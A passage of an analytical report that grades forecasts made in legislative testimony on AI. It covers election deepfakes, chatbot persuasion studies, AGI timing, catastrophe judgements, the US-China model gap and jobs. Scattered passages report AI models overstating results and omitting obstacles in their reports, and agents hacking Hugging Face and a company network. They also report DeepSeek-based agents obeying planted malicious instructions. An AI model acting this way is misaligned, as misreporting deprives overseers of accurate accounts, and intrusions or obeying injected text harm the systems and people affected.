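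Even a real effect on votes could easily go unnoticed. Suppose five million people vote in a state, a deepfake reaches 5% of them, and 1% of those it reaches switch from one candidate to the other. That is 2,500 people, or 0.05% of voters, and it moves the margin by 5,000 votes, which could decide a very close race. But a pollster would need to question about four million people to distinguish a change of that size from chance, and still would not know the cause.

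The effect of deepfakes on votes is hard to measure because researchers cannot randomly expose half a country to a fake during a real campaign, and the people who see one differ from those who don't. In one survey, 48% of American respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice, but people are poor judges of what changed their minds.

Some harms did not depend on changing how people voted. Stockwell describes sexual deepfakes of female British politicians, which may discourage women from standing for office. He also mentions a real candidate who received abuse after a rumour that AI had invented him. In the United States, some people claimed that Biden's televised address about leaving the race was fake. Simon had warned senators about this "liar's dividend", in which the existence of deepfakes makes genuine recordings easier to dismiss.

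### How well chatbots persuade

Altman was concerned about persuasion through conversation, which researchers can test experimentally. They ask people for their opinion on a political question, randomly assign some to talk with a chatbot that tries to persuade them, and then ask again. A control group has no persuasive conversation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much AI models changed people's political views, using 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. A conversation with GPT-4o moved them 2.94 points further than a 200-word message written by the same model, an advantage of 41%. This implies a shift of about 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect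 remained.

Tailoring the argument to the person, as Russell had described, added little. The researchers gave the models people's stated views and, in some versions, personal details such as age and party. This raised the persuasive effect by 0.43 points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. Instructing models to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked much better, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

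*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a smaller project, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear benefit from interaction either, which counts against Altman's concern, though the larger study was better able to detect a difference of three points.

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion about candidates instead of issues during the 2024 campaign. They had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Trump or Harris. The effects on candidate preference were larger than video advertisements usually produce, and were strongest among people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate. About a third of the shift remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.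 Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so Lin and colleagues could not show that the same would happen in an ordinary campaign.

By 2026 chatbots were more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with several groups, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did paid research and could win up to £1,000.

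| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters coached using the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

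Changing people's opinions may not change what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points, but the versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, which suggests that in an election a chatbot might do more to get supporters to vote than to convert opponents.

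Participants in all these experiments were paid, and getting voters to talk to a political chatbot is much harder in a real campaign. If 1% of voters had a conversation that moved them ten points, average opinion would shift by 0.1 points at first and about 0.04 points a month later. The petition study also concluded that the main obstacle may be getting people's attention. Chilson had made much the same point about distribution.

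There is little sign that persuasive chatbots mattered in 2024. In the IPIE count, 90% of incidents involved making content such as images, recordings and posts. By 2026, political campaigns and covert influence operations were reportedly using AI to hold text conversations, according to the study of debaters.

### Whether laws and safeguards helped

Some of the calm in 2024 may have come from the warnings themselves, which can help prevent what they predict. The best evidence for deterrence comes from *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of people who make political content, including influencers and consultants. These creators tended to use AI openly, or to promote someone rather than smear an opponent, because they wanted to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. The study explains why some creators held back, but it does not show how many fakes there would otherwise have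 been.

Company safeguards were uneven. For *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) asked three image generators for pictures of the candidates every week for the last three months of the campaign. The companies took fundamentally different approaches, so a user who was refused by one generator could try another.

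Several states passed laws on election deepfakes, including Minnesota, whose law Simon mentioned to the senators. Most such laws only require people to disclose that they used AI, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). Someone who wants to deceive voters is unlikely to add a label and, as Cohn had objected in 2023, can use ordinary editing if the law covers only AI. The fine for the New Hampshire call was based on older robocall rules, which apply with or without AI. A state jury acquitted the man responsible of criminal charges in 2025.

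The available counts can't be used to test the laws by comparing similar states with and without them, because most of the fakes showed national figures and circulated online, where voters in every state could see them.

The threat has also changed since 2024. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes more sophisticated fakes in the 2025 elections, as well as attempts to reduce turnout. Any effect the laws and warnings had in 2024 may not last.

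### Verdicts on the election forecasts

Fakes did appear, as predicted. Marcus's forecast about outsiders was also correct, if "affect our elections" means trying to influence them. Foreign actors produced at least a fifth of the incidents in the worldwide count, and networks linked to Russia, China and Iran were active in the American campaign. He deserves only modest credit, because foreign groups had already interfered in elections with older tools.

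The claim that fakes would be widespread was partly right. They appeared in most countries that voted, but researchers found only a few hundred cases, a small share of all misinformation. Schumer's remark that every election would be affected is too vague to score. If he meant that every election would have a recorded incident, he was wrong for a fifth of the countries.

The claim that fakes would change votes or results cannot be scored because no witness said how many votes or which results would change. If Marcus meant that AI would decide a major election in 2024, no public evidence supports him, though a small effect in a close race could have gone undetected. His statement that democracy was "threatened" cannot be scored either.

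Altman expressed a concern, not a forecast, so his remark gets no verdict, but the experiments show that the ability he worried about is real. Russell was describing what he thought systems could already do. Writing a million messages in a four-hour morning means about 70 a second, which is plausible for a large computing service, but delivering them and getting people to read them is much harder. His claim that tailoring has a far greater effect looks wrong on the best evidence so far.

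The sceptics did better on 2024. Chilson's point about distribution held. He also saw no reason to expect AI to change the ratio of truth to deception, but nobody has measured that ratio. Cohn was describing the evidence as of September 2023, and if he also meant that deepfakes would not noticeably change votes in 2024, that held too. Both men benefit because small effects are hard to measure, which makes a forecast of no effect very hard to refute. Neither addressed how persuasive a long conversation with a chatbot might be, so the later experiments do not count against them.

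## Sceptical forecasts

Witnesses who expected AI to develop slowly made forecasts that are hard to refute, as Chilson and Cohn did about elections. Their testimony includes guesses about when AGI would arrive, claims about what language models could not do, and judgements that a catastrophe was unlikely. Most of the guesses about AGI are still unresolved, but by December 2026 there was plenty of evidence about what language models could do.

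Marcus counts as a sceptic here only about what AI systems can do. He also warned of harm to elections and security, partly because he thought the systems were unreliable. Those warnings are scored under the rules for forecasts of harm.

### Two guesses at a date

In May 2023 Marcus told Blumenthal that "we're not that close" to AGI, despite the media hype. He then described AGI's eventual effect on jobs, adding "maybe let's say it's 50 years", according to Hendrix's transcript. Four months later LeCun asked the Senate Intelligence Committee to imagine human-level AI, "let's say a decade or two from now", and warned that "the number may be wrong".

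Nobody had asked either man for a date. Marcus was talking about employment and LeCun about why AI models should be open, and both said "let's say", which suggests that their numbers were only examples. If these are treated as forecasts, LeCun's runs to September 2043 and Marcus's to about May 2073, so both are unresolved. Marcus's "not that close" cannot be scored because it has no deadline, although it was right if he meant that AGI would not arrive within three years.

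LeCun was hardly a sceptic about when human-level AI would arrive. His range ends within two months of the "couple of decades" in Bengio's written statement, and Bengio wrote that he, LeCun and Hinton had all revised their estimates of the date. Bengio and LeCun differed on whether it could arrive in the next few years. Arrival in 2029 would fall within Bengio's range but before LeCun's begins.

### Why "not soon" looks right until it fails

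A forecast that something will not happen by a certain date can fail on any day before then, but can come true only when the date passes. Until it fails or the date passes, each month without the event seems to confirm it. The reverse is true of a forecast that the event will happen, which can come true early but can fail only when the date passes.

Repeated forecasts make this worse. Suppose AGI arrives in the fifteenth year after a hearing, and every January until then, four people state how likely it is to arrive that year.

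| Chance stated each January | Average Brier score over 15 years |
|---|---|
| 0% every year | 0.067 |
| 5% every year | 0.063 |
| 5% for 12 years, then 50% | 0.052 |
| 50% every year | 0.25 |

The forecaster who called AGI impossible every year scores almost as well as the one who warned of it three years ahead, and far better than the one who always said 50%. Yet the three years of warning would have been very useful to a legislature. The 15 forecasts all depend on one event, so a scorer should group them. The scorer should also check whether a sceptic raised their estimate as evidence came in.

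According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the UK government thought in 2023 that generative AI was unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025. That forecast was correct. Even in the hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, people made the important decisions. But in April 2026 Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network on its own, so the forecast would have been wrong if it had covered a few more months.

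A long deadline also protects a forecast from scrutiny, since few of the people who heard Marcus give his 50-year estimate in 2023 will be able to check it in 2073. But Marcus took more of a risk than Bengio in one respect, because AGI in 2030 would fall well within Bengio's range and would show that Marcus's estimate was badly wrong.

### Planning and reasoning

LeCun's written and spoken claims differed in strength, as Amodei's did. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he wrote that language models had "limited abilities to reason" and admitted that their success had surprised him. In the hearing, he said they were "not capable of planning" and "not capable of reasoning". He explained that a model could retrieve a plan from its training data and adapt it, but that this was closer to memory than to planning. He thought only systems built for games such as Go, poker and Diplomacy could really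 plan.

LeCun and Marcus were describing the models of 2023, and neither told senators that language models would never plan. The written version of the claim was fair, as AutoGPT's failures showed. Jensen, who testified alongside LeCun, objected that retrieval was already useful to military planners, so the distinction between retrieval and planning may have mattered less in practice than LeCun suggested.

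LeCun forecast that AI able to plan in real situations would come "over the next decade, probably", which gives a deadline of September 2033. A fair criterion is that an AI system makes and carries out a plan outside a game, and could not have copied that plan from its training data. By this standard, the forecast came true about seven years before the deadline. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 met the criterion. So did the models that later took over Zero Energy, where nobody had planted a way in. A model that produced the first proof of a conjecture also could not have copied that proof, because none existed before.

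LeCun also predicted how this would come about. He expected systems that plan their answers to satisfy a set of constraints, instead of producing one word after another. These would be "very different from the ones that currently exist", and more controllable and secure. But o1, the first of OpenAI's reasoning models, still produced its text piece by piece, and models of that kind went much further than his testimony suggested they would. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could plan, but they were not easy to control. LeCun could fairly reply that they are not the systems he described, so that part of his forecast is still open.

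Marcus made a looser forecast, that in 20 years people would look back on the AI of 2023 as unreliable, unable to plan properly and limited in its reasoning. People could already see its planning and reasoning that way by early 2026, when METR's time horizon had risen from five minutes to about 12 hours. The forecast held, but Marcus deserves little credit for it because hardly anyone expected AI to go two decades without improving. He did not say the improvement would take 20 years, but a senator who understood him that way would have been badly misled.

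### What remains true about errors

The sceptics were more clearly right about reliability. Marcus spoke of the systems' "inherent unreliability", and LeCun thought language models too unreliable for the defence uses Jensen had in mind. Mythos Preview's flawed virus plans show that the problem remained three years later.

Some newer errors are harder to notice. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed more often than their predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such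 as a missing file. Klobuchar could spot an invented polling place by checking one address, but someone who receives a long report from an agent may have to redo much of the work to find out what went wrong.

LeCun told senators that the lack of an efficient way to train machines was "why we don't have self-driving cars", although a few companies were already running driverless taxis in parts of some American cities. By November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. That same month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure. If LeCun meant a car that can drive anywhere a person can, his statement was still true.

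### The sceptics' replies

Marcus raised the main objection to these results before they existed, when he told Blumenthal that the biggest scientific problem in understanding the models was how they generalise, meaning what they memorise and what they can do that is new. The more of a test's content was in a model's training data, the less its score shows about how the model will handle something unfamiliar. A rising benchmark score could therefore come partly from memory. The new proofs and the attack on Zero Energy are good evidence that models can do new things in mathematics and hacking, where a program can check success, but Epoch's tests of office research suggest that this ability does not carry over easily to other work.

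LeCun gave a historical version of this reply. He said that AI researchers had repeatedly believed a new idea would lead to human-level intelligence, and each time it had solved some problems and then fallen short. Language models may be another such case. He also pointed out that a child can easily learn to clear a table and fill a dishwasher, and nothing a model does on a computer answers that objection. Still, the systems of 2026 write code, prove theorems and pass virology tests, a much wider range of abilities than a Go program had, so the historical pattern is weaker evidence than it was in 2023.

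A third reply is that the critics were describing plain language models, whereas the successful systems have extra training, tools and a loop that lets them try again. This is fair to LeCun, who referred to "current" models. But if every improved system is treated as a new kind of system, no result could count against a claim about language models.

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, rejected the idea of general intelligence. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that "there is no form of universal intelligence that can ever dominate", and that human intelligence is just one form (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). His view, if accepted, is a good reason to distrust forecasts of AGI, but it rules out Marcus's forecast of 50 years as much as Saunders's forecast of three. At the same session Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier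 AI Taskforce, called AI "underhyped" because, he said, exponential growth always takes people by surprise.

Russell, who was deeply worried about AI, told the committee that language models lacked the ability to make and carry out long-term plans. LeCun said nearly the same, but their agreement about the models' weaknesses did not settle how long those weaknesses would last. Russell added that he could not say with any certainty that fixing such shortcomings would take more than 20 years.

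### The Lords committee on catastrophe

The committee heard 41 expert witnesses and published its conclusions on 2 February 2024. It was sceptical about disaster, but thought it "highly likely" that models would improve within three years in areas such as complex tasks and error correction. Models did improve on complex tasks.

Some of its phrases also appear on the official British probability scale that the NCSC uses, so the table gives their meaning there.

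| Judgement | Deadline | Meaning on the official scale | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks "not likely" | 2 February 2027 | Not a term on the scale | Still open |
| Open models "unlikely" to outclass the best closed ones | 2 February 2027 | 25–35% that they do | Still open |
| "Almost certain" that existential risks will not occur | 2 February 2027 | At most 5% that they do | Still open |
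| "Highly likely" that they will not occur within ten years | 2 February 2034 | 10–20% that they do | Still open |

With two months left, the three judgements due in February 2027 look very likely to hold. The best open models were still several months behind, and no known AI incident in Britain had come near the committee's threshold for a catastrophe. That threshold is not quite clear, because the committee's summary refers to more than 1,000 British deaths "and" tens of billions of pounds in damage, but the chapter on risk has "and/or". A cyberattack that cost £15 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe only under the second wording.

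If the committee meant "highly likely" in the official sense, its ten-year judgement left a 10% to 20% chance of a global threat to human life by 2034. Yet it called the overall chance "remote", which means 5% at most on the same scale, and described concerns about existential risk as "exaggerated". It probably used "highly likely" more loosely. Because the intended numbers are uncertain, the judgement should get no Brier score. A forecast about human extinction also could not be scored if extinction occurred.

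The committee also had less evidence for "not likely" than the phrase suggests. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told it that an AI catastrophe, unlike a pandemic, had no agreed warning signs. Without them, three years with no visible trouble could mean that the danger was low or that nobody knew what to look for. The committee recognised this "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, to publish warning indicators as an immediate priority.

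Lord Strasburger criticised the three-year horizon when the Lords debated the findings in November 2024. In Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, he summarises the finding as a remote chance of existential disaster, but not within three years, and calls this "not very reassuring for those of us who hope to live longer". His summary omits the ten-year judgement, but his complaint has some force, because preparation for a danger more than three years away may need to start within the three years the inquiry covered.

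### Two statements to the Senate forum

Guests at the December 2023 AI Insight Forum on "doomsday scenarios" submitted written statements and were not under oath. The computer scientist Andrew Ng complained of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" (Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*). The phrase contains no event or date, so it cannot be scored.

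In *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus, PhD*, Titus (2023) made no forecast about the biological danger from AI. Titus accepted that nobody could prove there was no risk, but said it would be evidence of danger if a model designed a pathogen with a useful trait never seen in nature and experiments confirmed it. Titus also wanted researchers to measure whether sequences designed by AI passed DNA synthesis companies' checks more easily than sequences designed by an expert.

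Titus had found no comparison with the internet, but researchers soon began to make one, starting with the RAND and OpenAI trials of 2024. There is much less public evidence on new pathogens. Anthropic judged that its Mythos models had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons, but that judgement is broader than the experiment Titus described.

Titus gave one warning, that if fear led to needless limits on AI in biology, people would die because new medicines came late and others would go hungry because food production stalled. This forecast is conditional and has no date or number, which makes it as hard to score as many of the alarming ones.

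## The gap between the United States and China

In 2023 several witnesses told legislators that Chinese developers were well behind American ones. Most of this testimony described the situation at the time and made no prediction, although one witness expected the American lead to last. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's o1. Many people took this as proof that the earlier testimony had been wrong, but the release did not contradict descriptions of the situation in 2023.

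### What the witnesses said

Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, which sold data services to the Pentagon, testified to a House Armed Services subcommittee on 18 July 2023. The House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024) records him saying that the United States had "clearly raced ahead" on large language models. He then forecast that China was "likely going to squash a lot of the technology" because it was "impossible to censor". He also warned that the Chinese government was spending three times as much on AI as the US government.

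At the same hearing, Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said that a year earlier he would have given China the advantage in data and called hardware a toss-up. He now thought language models might be shifting the competition in America's favor. He also expressed a "hope" that censorship would spoil the data available to Chinese developers, but this hope is not a forecast.

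A week later, Russell told senators that people had "slightly overstated" the threat. He had visited China's main AI institutions the month before. According to Hendrix's transcript, he said Chinese firms had mostly built "copycat systems" much worse than the American originals, and were "not really that close" on reasoning and planning. He rated Britain as the closest competitor. Russell thought China was extremely good at recognising faces and voices, and recalled that about 40 of 50 award-winning Chinese start-ups sold mainly to state security. He blamed the lack of basic breakthroughs partly on publication targets, which left academics little freedom to think about hard problems.

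Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gave the longest estimate of the gap. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) quoted his article with Toner and Jenny Xiao, in which they wrote that on language models China "trails years, not months". He also forecast that the American lead "should endure". Huey-Meei Chang, in a statement published by Schumer's office, cited a July 2023 study in which the best Chinese models were "not far behind" Western ones. Chang added that China did not need to be at the cutting edge to win.

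The tone had changed by May 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz of Texas asked four executives how close China was. Altman said that American models were the best but that the lead was "not a huge amount of time". Lisa Su of the chip company AMD said China was "certainly catching up", and Brad Smith of Microsoft forecast that the race "will likely remain close". Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) includes all three answers, and Fortune (2025) also reported Altman's. The executives wanted faster permits, light regulation and wide access to foreign markets, and a narrow lead helped their case.

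### Time, quality, chips and adoption

These witnesses measured the gap in different ways. The gap in time is how long ago the best American model could first do what the best Chinese model can do now. The gap in quality is the difference between the two models today. The gap in quality can grow while the gap in time stays the same, because the gap in quality also depends on how fast models are improving. If the length of task an agent can complete doubles every 131 days, which is METR's estimate of the trend since 2023, a developer eight months behind has agents that can complete tasks a little over a quarter as long as the leader's can. If that length doubled once a year, they could complete tasks nearly two-thirds as long.

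A country's supply of chips affects how many models it can train and how many people can use them, but a developer with fewer chips may still build one very good model. In 2023 Ding reported that 17 of the Chinese language models he and Xiao had studied used chips from the American company NVIDIA, while only three used Chinese chips.

Ding's main subject was adoption, or how widely businesses use a technology once it exists. He split the indicators in a 2020 innovation index into those measuring invention and those measuring adoption. China's average world rank was 13.8 for invention, close to America's 11.9, but 47.2 for adoption, compared with America's 26.9. In 2018, over 85% of American firms used cloud computing, more than double the Chinese share. Delaney, covering the hearing for the *South China Morning Post*, led with Ding's argument that analysts were overestimating China's ability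 to put AI to use. However, the figures were already old, and none measured chatbot use.

Smith used "adoption" to mean use by the rest of the world, and he thought the country whose technology was used most there would win. China could do well by that measure even if its own small businesses were slow to use AI.

### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese investment firm that used AI for high-speed trading. DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, on 26 December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. Anyone could download both. DeepSeek trained R1 by rewarding correct answers, mostly in mathematics and coding, and the model learned to write longer chains of reasoning and to go back over its steps.

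DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics contest for American school students and o1 scored 79.2%, a difference of less than one question in 30. It also reported that o1 led on a set of graduate-level science questions, by 75.7% to 71.5%. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, a little over four months before R1. In December it had announced o3, which did better than both models but was not yet on sale.

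American shares lost about $1 trillion in value a week after R1 came out, including $589 billion at NVIDIA, according to *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (Thierer, 2025). A reported training cost of under $6 million, far less than American companies were spending, seems to have convinced some investors that good AI no longer needed many expensive chips.

That figure was for V3. As Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies explained to a House Science subcommittee in April 2025, DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours of chip time and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. The total left out the hundreds of experiments before the final run (Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek*). Allen said it also left out the later fine-tuning, but DeepSeek's technical report includes about $10,000 for it. The total also excludes salaries and the price of the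 chips. In September 2025 DeepSeek put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000.

Allen also cited an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers. This is consistent with the smaller figure, which is the notional rent for a single successful run, because the larger sum covers the purchase of machines that the two firms could use for years.

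V3 was still much cheaper than its American equivalents. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told the same subcommittee that it had cost about a tenth as much as equivalent American models from eight months earlier (Fist (2025), in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*). Fist argued that this was not far off the normal trend, because the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold each year. Over eight months, that trend would cut the cost by a factor of about 2.5. The remaining factor of four is about an extra year of progress, so Fist somewhat understated what DeepSeek had achieved. But the American figure relied on an outside estimate of the computing behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that estimate could be well off.

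### Measuring the gap

The witnesses at that April hearing disagreed about how close China was to the United States in AI. Thierer, of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, titled the first part of his statement "China Has Caught Up". Haley Stevens (2025), the subcommittee's senior Democrat, described R1 as on par with some of the most advanced American systems. Allen thought that DeepSeek's January models matched the best American ones of the previous summer, and Fist estimated that the company was about eight months behind.

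Fist took the American model with about the same benchmark scores as V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared when the two had finished training. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, so the gap between release dates was only six months. The longer gap between training dates is more relevant to the developers' abilities, and the release gap to what customers could buy. R1 was even closer to the American models on the problems it was trained for, so Allen's comparison with the summer of 2024 fits V3 better than R1.

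Comparing a single pair of models can mislead, because one may happen to suit the tests. Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into one index and measured how long Chinese models took to reach each level after an American model had. In early 2026 it reported that the lag since 2023 had averaged seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

| Source | Method | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ding, 2023 | Specialists' judgement of Chinese language models | "Years, not months" |
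| Fist, 2025 | V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by end of training | About 8 months |
| Release dates | V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 months |
| Release dates | R1 and the preview of o1 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Index of many benchmarks, 2023 onwards | 7 months on average |

Much of the narrowing that appears in the table, from years to months, comes from differences between the methods. On Epoch's index, the gap was always under two years in this period.

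In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them. The difference was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model also matched DeepSeek's performance at 35% lower cost on average, which weakened the idea that Chinese AI was always cheaper. Agents built on one DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they processed.

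The evaluation measured quality on one date, so it does not give the gap in months. It came from a department that was promoting exports of American AI, but its main result points in the same direction as Epoch's.

In late 2026 the best open models were Chinese but still some months behind the leading American ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open models on one independent index on 3 December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). A lower score does not always show a lack of ability. Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October.

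Comparisons of public models can also miss models that companies have not released. Axios reported in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had models far more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders know even less about Chinese companies' unreleased models.

### Copying, engineering and chips

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can send a rival's model many thousands of questions and train its own model to give similar answers, which is far cheaper than developing one from scratch. In April 2025 the House Science Committee was examining OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to The Washington Times (2025). Eight days after the hearing, the House Select Committee on China accused DeepSeek of using data "unlawfully obtained" from American AI companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek labeled national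 security threat in bipartisan House committee report* (2025). The Select Committee's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) also called the company a serious threat to national security.

DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3's web training data probably contained some AI-written text. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, which would have made the reasoning harder to copy but does not rule out distillation of ordinary answers.

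The accusations later spread to other companies. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese firms of distillation on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Reuters found in November that people close to the matter disagreed about how much distillation had narrowed the gap. One American official said Washington saw it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

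If distillation is the main cause, Chinese firms may be able to follow closely but not overtake, because they need a better model to learn from. However, the witnesses in April warned against treating Chinese progress as just imitation, according to Akin Gump's *House Science Convenes Hearing on DeepSeek* (2025). Allen said that some of DeepSeek's efficiency gains came from tricks American firms already knew but had kept private, and that others were new.

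Part of that engineering was a response to American export controls. The controls of October 2022 covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. NVIDIA reduced the data exchange speed of some of its chips and legally sold them to China for a year, until the government tightened the rules. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on one of these chips, the H800. Many of its improvements reduce the need for chips to exchange data quickly, which is good evidence that it did use H800s. Allen noted that it may have had banned chips as well.

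Thierer thought that export controls would not contain Chinese AI. Fist called them the main, and perhaps the only, obstacle to parity, and quoted DeepSeek's founder as saying that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. V3 is a poor test of this disagreement because DeepSeek could have bought its chips during the year when sales were legal. The gap in late 2026 is a better test, but it fits both views, since China was still behind after three years of tighter rules, as Fist would expect, but only by months, which is consistent with Thierer's view. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls, and smuggling makes it hard to say how many chips they kept out of China.

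### Whether DeepSeek refuted the earlier testimony

Russell made no forecast, so R1's release could not have made him wrong. His description was probably fair in July 2023, when no Chinese model matched GPT-4, but it went out of date quickly. Eighteen months later DeepSeek was close to the frontier in reasoning, which he had singled out as a weakness, and had made some advances of its own. A senator who took "not really that close" as a guide to the next few years would have been badly misled.

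Ding's "years, not months" also described the gap at the time. It looks too long by Epoch's measure, although he was judging more than benchmark scores, and Chang's source was closer. Ding's forecast that the American lead "should endure" has done better, because every measure since has put American models ahead. A lead of four months would satisfy that forecast as well as one of four years. Because it has no end date, it can't be conclusively confirmed, though it could still fail.

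| Witness | Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | China would "squash" much of the technology | Cannot be scored |
| Ding | The American lead "should endure" | Still open |
| Ding | American regulation would not let China race ahead | Untested, so cannot be scored |
| Allen | Huawei would probably make far more AI chips "in the near future" | Cannot be scored |
| Smith | The race "will likely remain close" | Cannot be scored |

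Wang's forecast has no deadline, but the evidence so far is against it. Chinese companies have released many competitive models, and the censorship he thought impossible has proved workable. DeepSeek's chatbot suppresses some topics the Chinese government dislikes, as Fist pointed out, but millions of people have used it anyway.

Ding's second forecast applied only if Congress regulated AI. He told senators that fear of China racing ahead was no reason to avoid regulation. By December 2026 Congress had passed none of the major proposals to regulate the most advanced models, so nobody could check whether he was right.

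Allen's only dated figure was that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC expected to be able to process 50,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. He was reporting the company's plan, and SMIC does not publish the capacity figure needed to check it. Smith did not define "close". If he meant less than a year, his forecast had held for the 19 months since the hearing.

Altman's and Su's statements were about the present, so they are not scored as forecasts, but the later measurements support both. Thierer's claim that China had caught up was true when comparing R1 with o1 on some mathematics problems, but false for the two countries' best models overall. He also revisited his own earlier testimony, which witnesses rarely do. Ten months before, he had told another committee that American developers were "firmly in the driver's seat", and he opened his new statement by admitting that the speed of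 China's progress had stunned him.

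## Jobs

Blumenthal told the witnesses in May 2023 that his biggest nightmare was "the displacement of millions of workers". Their replies gave no number of jobs and no deadline, so most of their forecasts cannot be scored. By late 2026, the data showed little overall loss of employment in the United States, but a worse job market for young people in some occupations.

### Predictions without dates

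Altman expected a "significant impact on jobs" but said its form was very difficult to predict, according to Hendrix. He described GPT-4 as good at "tasks, not jobs", then said it would "entirely automate away some jobs" and create much better ones. He also predicted "far greater jobs on the other side of this". Montgomery said AI was "gonna change every job" and that some jobs would "transition away". Marcus accepted that new technologies had always brought new professions, but said "I think this one's gonna be different". He thought nobody knew whether that would take 10 years or a hundred.

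Altman and Marcus disagreed about how far history is a guide. Altman saw "one long technological revolution" in which people keep finding better things to do. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu gave senators a less comforting history that November. In *Written Testimony*, Acemoglu (2023) argued that good jobs accompanied rapid automation after the Second World War because new technologies also created new tasks for workers. Since 1980, he wrote, companies had used digital technology mostly to automate, and this explained more than half of the rise in American wage inequality. If he is right, the number of jobs can grow for decades while many workers' pay falls, so a forecast of "greater" jobs needs to specify what will be greater.

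Acemoglu thought early AI was heading towards automation and surveillance, but gave no date or measure for its effect on work. He also believed AGI was not feasible "within the next several decades", a forecast that is still open.

### Numbers from a workforce hearing

A Senate subcommittee on employment heard more figures on 31 October 2023. These figures are in the table and come from the Senate HELP Committee's *AI and the Future of Work* (2024).

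| Witness | Claim | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
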